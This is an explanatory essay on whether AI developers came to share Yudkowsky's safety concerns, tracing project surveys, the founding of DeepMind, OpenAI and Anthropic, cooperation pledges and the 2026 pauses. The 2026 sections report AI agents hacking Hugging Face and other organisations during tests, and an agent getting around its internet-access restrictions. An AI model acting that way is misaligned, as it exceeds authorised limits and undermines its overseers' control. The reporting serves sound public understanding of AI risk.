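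Yudkowsky said he had "never held out much hope" for approaching a random AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and showing its developers results that would make their AI safe. He didn't think the project that succeeded had to be MIRI's, but it would need a reasonable level of concern from the very beginning, which to him meant "way, way beyond" what he saw in any AI project at the time. He wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves rather than influence somebody else.

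The word "never" fits his 2003 admission to Hibbard that guidelines alone could not make a project safe, but it fits 2001 less well. He was then publishing recommendations for every developer, and he wanted any project that found itself in a hard takeoff to call an adviser at the Institute, the kind of last-minute help he later dismissed. He may have had little hope even then and thought it worth trying because it took little work. But in 2001 he planned to spread his theory as widely as possible, and by 2013 he summarized MIRI's mission as "just go do it".

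Yudkowsky doubted late help mainly because programmers who start with arbitrary methods everywhere probably can't fit a friendly design around them later. A friendly design can still use almost any method for some of its parts. For example, it may not matter how one part finds a mathematical proof if another part can check it. Amodei asked about a hypothetical Google vision system that had learned from data and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one into a friendly AI, as long as it only described the world and didn't decide how the AI should modify itself. So he thought safety researchers might be able to use a builder's components, even if a builder with a finished AI couldn't use their theory.

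Steinhardt disagreed that safety always had to come first. He thought the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later a project could add it. Building safety in from the start would take the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody would have to convince the builders before they began. Yudkowsky accepted the need for an early start but not the outreach that went with it. His position made sense only if MIRI or an equally concerned project would build the first general AI. Muehlhauser was more interested in winning over academics, and thought technical research did this better than essays on strategy. He also thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Yudkowsky had just said he didn't expect to be able to help that kind of project.

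## Did developers come to share the concern, and did it change the race?

Yudkowsky's case for shared concern included the prediction that general AI should be safer if the people who build it care about making it friendly. By 2026, the heads of several leading companies had said they were worried. In May 2023, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Their companies have competed hard to build more capable systems ever since.

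### What developers thought around 2010

In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, discussed the Singularity Institute's work by phone with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. Dario Amodei, then a young physicist, joined in. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the notes together and kept arguing by email for another month.

Tallinn thought the Institute's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He said the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". He mentioned one exception, Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Tallinn knew of between two and five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how he counted. This was the impression of a supporter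 vouching for the Institute, but he had no reason to understate how many others shared its worries.

Tallinn put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague terms that he expected them not to apply at all to what actually happened. He thought there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what people imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He also thought that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system was. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It has little in common with the seed AI the Institute had been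 planning for.

Karnofsky imagined a general AI that worked like Google Maps. It would predict the result of each possible action, score the results against what its user wanted, and report the best action. It would never act by itself. He thought a greedy or malicious owner could do enormous harm with such a program, but that friendliness research would not help, because that kind of owner would not use the research.

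Tallinn replied that a developer could turn the program into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asked for the best action and carried it out. Competition would also push owners to let their programs act without waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but did not think it mattered much, since the first reckless owner would probably win anyway. Tallinn's prediction has held up well. Companies first sold language models that answered questions, then ran similar models in loops that browse the web and write software with little supervision. Many of the developers knew the arguments against creating such agents.

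Surveys from the same period covered more developers, but in less depth. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the views of 21 people who attended the AGI-09 conference in March 2009, all but four of whom were doing AI research. The survey asked them to imagine that the first AI able to hold a convincingly human conversation came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company, and to estimate the probability of a bad outcome for humanity in each case. A magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), reports that four respondents put the probability above 60% whoever built the AI. Only four gave the same figure in all three cases, so most thought the risk depended on who built it first. Some worried mainly about the AI, and others about the people who would control it.

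Twenty-one people at one conference are a small and unusual sample. As AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out, they were probably more optimistic than other experts about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Their median estimate gave AI an even chance of passing the conversation test by 2040. At the AGI-11 conference two years later, about 85% of 60 participants thought general AI would benefit humankind, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018). These results are compatible, because someone can expect AI to do good on the whole and still see a one-in-five chance of disaster. But attendees who expected a bad outcome had still come to a conference about building general AI, and neither survey measured whether they had changed their own projects because of the danger, as Yudkowsky was asking developers to do.

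### Counting the projects

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, tried to measure what developers were doing about safety. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) looked for every active project in the world and found 45, in 30 countries. Most were not active on safety. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey with a wider search and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. They also found 25 projects that the 2017 survey had missed, 24 of which were still active in 2020 and are included in the 72.

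They counted a project as engaged with safety if it tried to make its own AI safe or said it supported safety work elsewhere, and they divided engaged projects into active and moderate.

| Set of projects | Total | Active on safety | Moderate | Dismissive | No position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as first counted | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2017, with projects found later | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
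| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

On the fuller count, engagement hardly changed in three years, from 27 of 70 projects in 2017 to 30 of 72 in 2020. Between the first and last rows of the table, the engaged share rises from 38% to 42% and the number of engaged projects nearly doubles, but most of that increase comes from better searching. Nearly twenty years after the Institute published its Guidelines, most projects still gave no public sign that they were working on safety.

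The figures are rough and could be off in either direction. Fitzgerald and her co-authors relied on public information, mostly in English, so they could have missed safety work that projects did privately. They could also have missed whole projects, and they estimated that about six were not yet visible. But a project didn't have to do much to count as engaged. Susaro, one of the 30 engaged projects, acknowledged the risks of general AI but considered them implausible if people built it correctly, which is close to the attitude Yudkowsky had been trying to change.

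Baum had found academic projects less likely than companies to be active on safety. In 2020 the difference was fairly small, with 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects active on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones. The difference by stated goal was somewhat larger. Of the projects that aimed only to benefit humanity, 11 of 20 were active on safety, compared with 4 of the 11 that aimed only to advance knowledge.

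Counting every project equally also gives hobby projects the same weight as laboratories. The smallest projects took up less than one person's working time, and the largest employed more than a hundred times as many people. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. DeepMind and OpenAI were both active on safety and did some of that research together. How worrying the inventory is therefore depends on which projects could have won the race. Yudkowsky feared that a careless project could beat the careful ones if people bred AI by directed evolution. If any careless project could have won, 42 projects with no visible interest in safety would have been alarming. If only the two leading companies could have won, the concern had already reached the developers who mattered.

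Fitzgerald and colleagues hoped that a risky race might be avoidable because most of the larger projects were in the United States or allied countries, many had humanitarian goals, and they shared staff, parent organisations and conferences. This remained largely true of the leading American companies in the following years. They employ each other's former staff and state much the same aims, but they raced anyway. Knowing a rival well can also be a reason to distrust it, and a company that sincerely wants to benefit humanity may conclude that it needs to win.

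Only three of the 72 projects in the inventory gave profit as a goal, though 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and her co-authors found only hints that work on general AI was producing short-term profits, and warned that such profits could affect whether companies would accept restrictive regulation. They also searched seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no general-AI projects. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies with far more money than most of these projects soon had a commercial reason to work on general AI.

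By then experts agreed fairly widely about what careful development would involve. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey that asked 92 leading experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what laboratories should do. Fifty-one replied, and GovAI's *New Survey*, an announcement of the results, reported broad agreement on many practices. Because the researchers had chosen people who knew the subject, and 41 of them didn't reply, the survey is better evidence of agreement among people who were already concerned than of universal concern.

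### How the concern created competitors

Some of the leading AI companies exist partly because their founders were worried about AI. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether safety had to come first, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease.

Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by getting the best developers onto a single team, an idea people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes how this hope failed. A single team would have solved the problem Armstrong and colleagues studied, because a developer with no rivals gains nothing by cutting corners. It would also have left everyone dependent on the team's judgement and on whoever owned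 the team.

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for $600 million. The next year Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman founded OpenAI. According to Fortune (2023), they made it a non-profit in response to the purchase, because they feared that Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. Musk had also reacted badly to Google co-founder Larry Page's view that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

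Mallaby tells the story as a betrayal. DeepMind had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, another technology investor, to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. They heard DeepMind's plans there, and Hassabis later felt that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. This account may favour Hassabis, whom Mallaby interviewed for more than 30 hours, although Mallaby said he also talked to about 100 people around Hassabis (Fortune, 2026).

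Hassabis and Musk were both acting at least partly on the concern that the Institute had wanted developers to have. Hassabis wanted one careful team because several teams might race, while Musk didn't trust a careful team inside Google and wanted a second one. In his early argument, Yudkowsky divided projects into those that took friendliness seriously and those that didn't, and said little about what happens when two projects that both take it seriously distrust each other.

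The same thing happened at OpenAI. Amodei, who had been unsure in 2011 whether there was a danger to avert, became its head of research, then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021 as a company focused on safety. Tallinn, who had told Karnofsky that the world needed many more safety-conscious groups, led Anthropic's first large round of investment. He had also been an early investor in DeepMind, so he had now helped fund two of the companies competing to build the most capable AI.

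In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic of his company, so this isn't a careful estimate. But the individual claims are plausible, and DeepMind's founders did use the Institute's conference to meet Peter Thiel.

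### Promises to cooperate

Developers who worried about a race also promised to avoid one. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Participants drew up 23 principles for AI, including one that teams should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Hassabis and Sutskever were among the signatories. The principle described what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2001, but it didn't define corner-cutting or specify what signatories should do when a rival did it.

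OpenAI made a more specific promise in its Charter of April 2018. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

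In the racing model's terms, OpenAI was promising to accept any winner that was careful. Such a commitment should make a race safer, but only if rivals believe it. To keep it, OpenAI would have to admit that it was behind, decide that a competitor's values were good enough, and persuade its investors to accept the result. Each of these gets harder as a company grows. By 2026 several companies might have claimed to meet the condition, and OpenAI was still competing with all of them.

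Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. This condition did not depend on its rivals. Anthropic dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

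A respectable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, it gives up its influence and may make the outcome worse. Builders had told Yudkowsky much the same in the 2000s. But several companies can each believe this about the others, and then none of them stops. The new condition also rarely applies when the leaders are close together, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Armstrong and colleagues had found the same pattern in their model, where a leader that knows the gap to the runner-up takes only as much care as that gap allows.

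### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, halted some of its own testing and training for several weeks.

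People inside the industry were also asking for a slower race. An employees' letter in July was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and countries would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Musk posted that Amodei was right.

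Amodei's views had changed a lot since 2011, when he thought the bomb might not exist or might look very different from what people imagined. But the step that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted, letting evaluators in, doesn't slow either company down. It is still worthwhile, because rivals can't keep an agreement about pace unless they can check each other's progress. The other two steps depend on companies and governments that had not agreed to them.

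OpenAI stopped again later in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

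These pauses are the best evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop while its competitors continue. They are limited evidence for the early argument, because OpenAI stopped after its agents had done something alarming that people could see and investigate. Yudkowsky worried about a system whose faults stay hidden until nobody can correct them. With such a system, even a company that reacts well to incidents would see no incident in time. The August pause also lasted only two weeks, and a company can stop for that long without losing its place in the race.

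Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Such a delay is weak evidence that a company's leader shares Amodei's view of the danger, because ordinary worries about lawsuits, embarrassment and hacking may be enough to cause it.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House to maintain internal controls and accept outside auditors. It was voluntary, and no court could enforce it. President Trump, who also signed it, promised never to "stifle" AI. More of the leading American companies backed the accord than had backed the Charter or Anthropic's policy, but it let the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

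### Did the warnings help?

One explanation of this record is that the warnings worked. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all employed people to study how AI might escape control, and did so before customers or governments required it. Much of the research that tests the Institute's old arguments comes from these companies, including the experiments by Chen and colleagues. If nobody had warned the founders, other people would probably have built similar systems with less interest in how they could fail. It is harder to show that this work has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, because the conditions for one have not yet arisen.

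Another explanation is that the warnings mainly drew more competitors into the race. Amodei's 2011 remark fits this explanation well, since people trying to defuse the bomb may have helped to set it off. Concern about AI brought founders and money into the field when few others took general AI seriously, and each new company gave the existing ones a reason to hurry. Google had built conversational language models before ChatGPT but had been slower to release them to the public.

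Whether adding a careful company to the race makes the world safer depends on how much it speeds up the others. Suppose there are four equally capable companies, each of which would run an 80% risk of disaster if it built general AI first. If two equally capable but more careful companies join, each with a 40% risk, the overall risk falls from 80% to about 67%. But if the added competition makes everyone rush, raising the risk to 95% for the careless companies and 60% for the careful ones, the overall risk becomes about 83%. The two careful companies have then made things slightly worse, even though each is safer than its careless rivals.

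Nobody knows which set of figures is more accurate. The warnings can also be blamed only so much for the race, because some kind of race would probably have started without DeepMind or OpenAI, perhaps a few years later. The neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 came from the University of Toronto and owed nothing to the Singularity Institute, and Google soon hired the people who had built it.

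Commercial pressure explains more of what happened once the companies existed. OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm with a cap on investors' returns to raise more money, and in 2025 it removed the cap. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board did not present this as a dispute about safety, but it could not enforce its decision even though it had legal authority to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors. In April 2026 Hassabis, who had once hoped for a single team, told an audience in London that DeepMind was "only one actor in this now". He counted five or six other leaders, as well as the Chinese laboratories. He wanted more international coordination on safety but thought current geopolitics made it very hard.

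Developers have not always given in to the pressure, as OpenAI did shelve a model it could have sold. But they have kept the voluntary safety commitments that required money or a few weeks' delay, and weakened or left unused those that might lose them the lead. Competition seems the best explanation, since the people who made the promises don't appear to have become less worried, and Amodei, if anything, became more worried.

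This counts against the simplest form of the early argument, in which a developer who understands the danger can be relied on to act accordingly. It counts less strongly against the claim that concern is necessary. A company whose leaders saw no danger would have had no reason to make the promises and would have been less likely to look for the faults that led OpenAI to stop.

### Yudkowsky's later view

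Yudkowsky came to think that even a group of careful developers who trusted each other would not be enough. In September 2021 he told invited guests in an online chat that the main difficulty was technical. Even if a handful of projects coordinated perfectly, he expected somebody else to build general AI and kill everyone between three months and two years later.

In the scenario he described, DeepMind builds general AI first and holds back. Another company follows a year later, and if it happens to be Anthropic, it may hold back too. After two years the technology reaches Facebook's researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from each other, and one of them runs the system at full power. In 2001 he had thought humanity might survive ten competing projects but not a hundred. He now expected the number of projects to grow from a few to a hundred while the first ones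 held back.

One guest objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since everyone would be safe if everyone agreed not to build the AI. Yudkowsky did not think humanity would ever coordinate that well, so he assumed the technology would spread and that any technical solution had to deal with that. Another guest suggested that the careful projects could build a friendly AI and use it to stop the careless ones, or offer them its benefits so they had no reason to build their own. Yudkowsky answered that an AI powerful enough to stop everybody else would be too hard to make safe in the time available.

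His argument depends on how long an agreement among the leaders would last and how long researchers would need to solve safety. The agreement lasts until the first capable project outside it catches up. If that project is two years behind, the leaders gain two years, and if they persuade it to join, they gain only the time until the next one catches up. Persuading more developers may therefore help less and less as the technology spreads. Two years would be plenty if researchers needed only one, but almost useless if they needed twenty. Yudkowsky was confident that they needed much more than two, but he had no working solution on which to base an estimate.

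People can also change the gap. Secrecy can lengthen it, and Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep discoveries private without harming their careers, because each published result brought the other projects closer. He noted less often that the cost of training has kept hobbyists from building the most capable models themselves. But some companies publish their trained models, so anyone can run them without paying most of that cost.

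He later added a qualification to the chat, after a colleague reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible won't try. He thought that at least some of the leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he advised anyone with the same preference to consider joining Hassabis, or whoever else was ahead, without being too picky. He thought an agreement would be better than none even if it postponed the end by only a year.

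In the same conversation he was sceptical about making the public afraid of AI research. He expected fear to gain a few months or perhaps two years but lose a great deal of goodwill, and thought officials might respond by building their own AI first. He argued that public hostility to the genetic modification of humans had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the work to other countries. He had made similar objections to Bill Joy's call for relinquishment twenty years earlier.

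By 2023 Yudkowsky was asking for something much like relinquishment. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes his demand that a moratorium on large new training runs be "indefinite and worldwide". Enforcing such a moratorium would require worldwide power. Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, has warned that fear of AI could prepare the way for a global tyranny, and has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist.

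Worldwide enforcement would be dangerous, whether or not one accepts the theology. In 2001, Yudkowsky tried to persuade developers because he expected governments to get the problem wrong. He turned to governments once he no longer believed that careful developers could protect people from careless ones.
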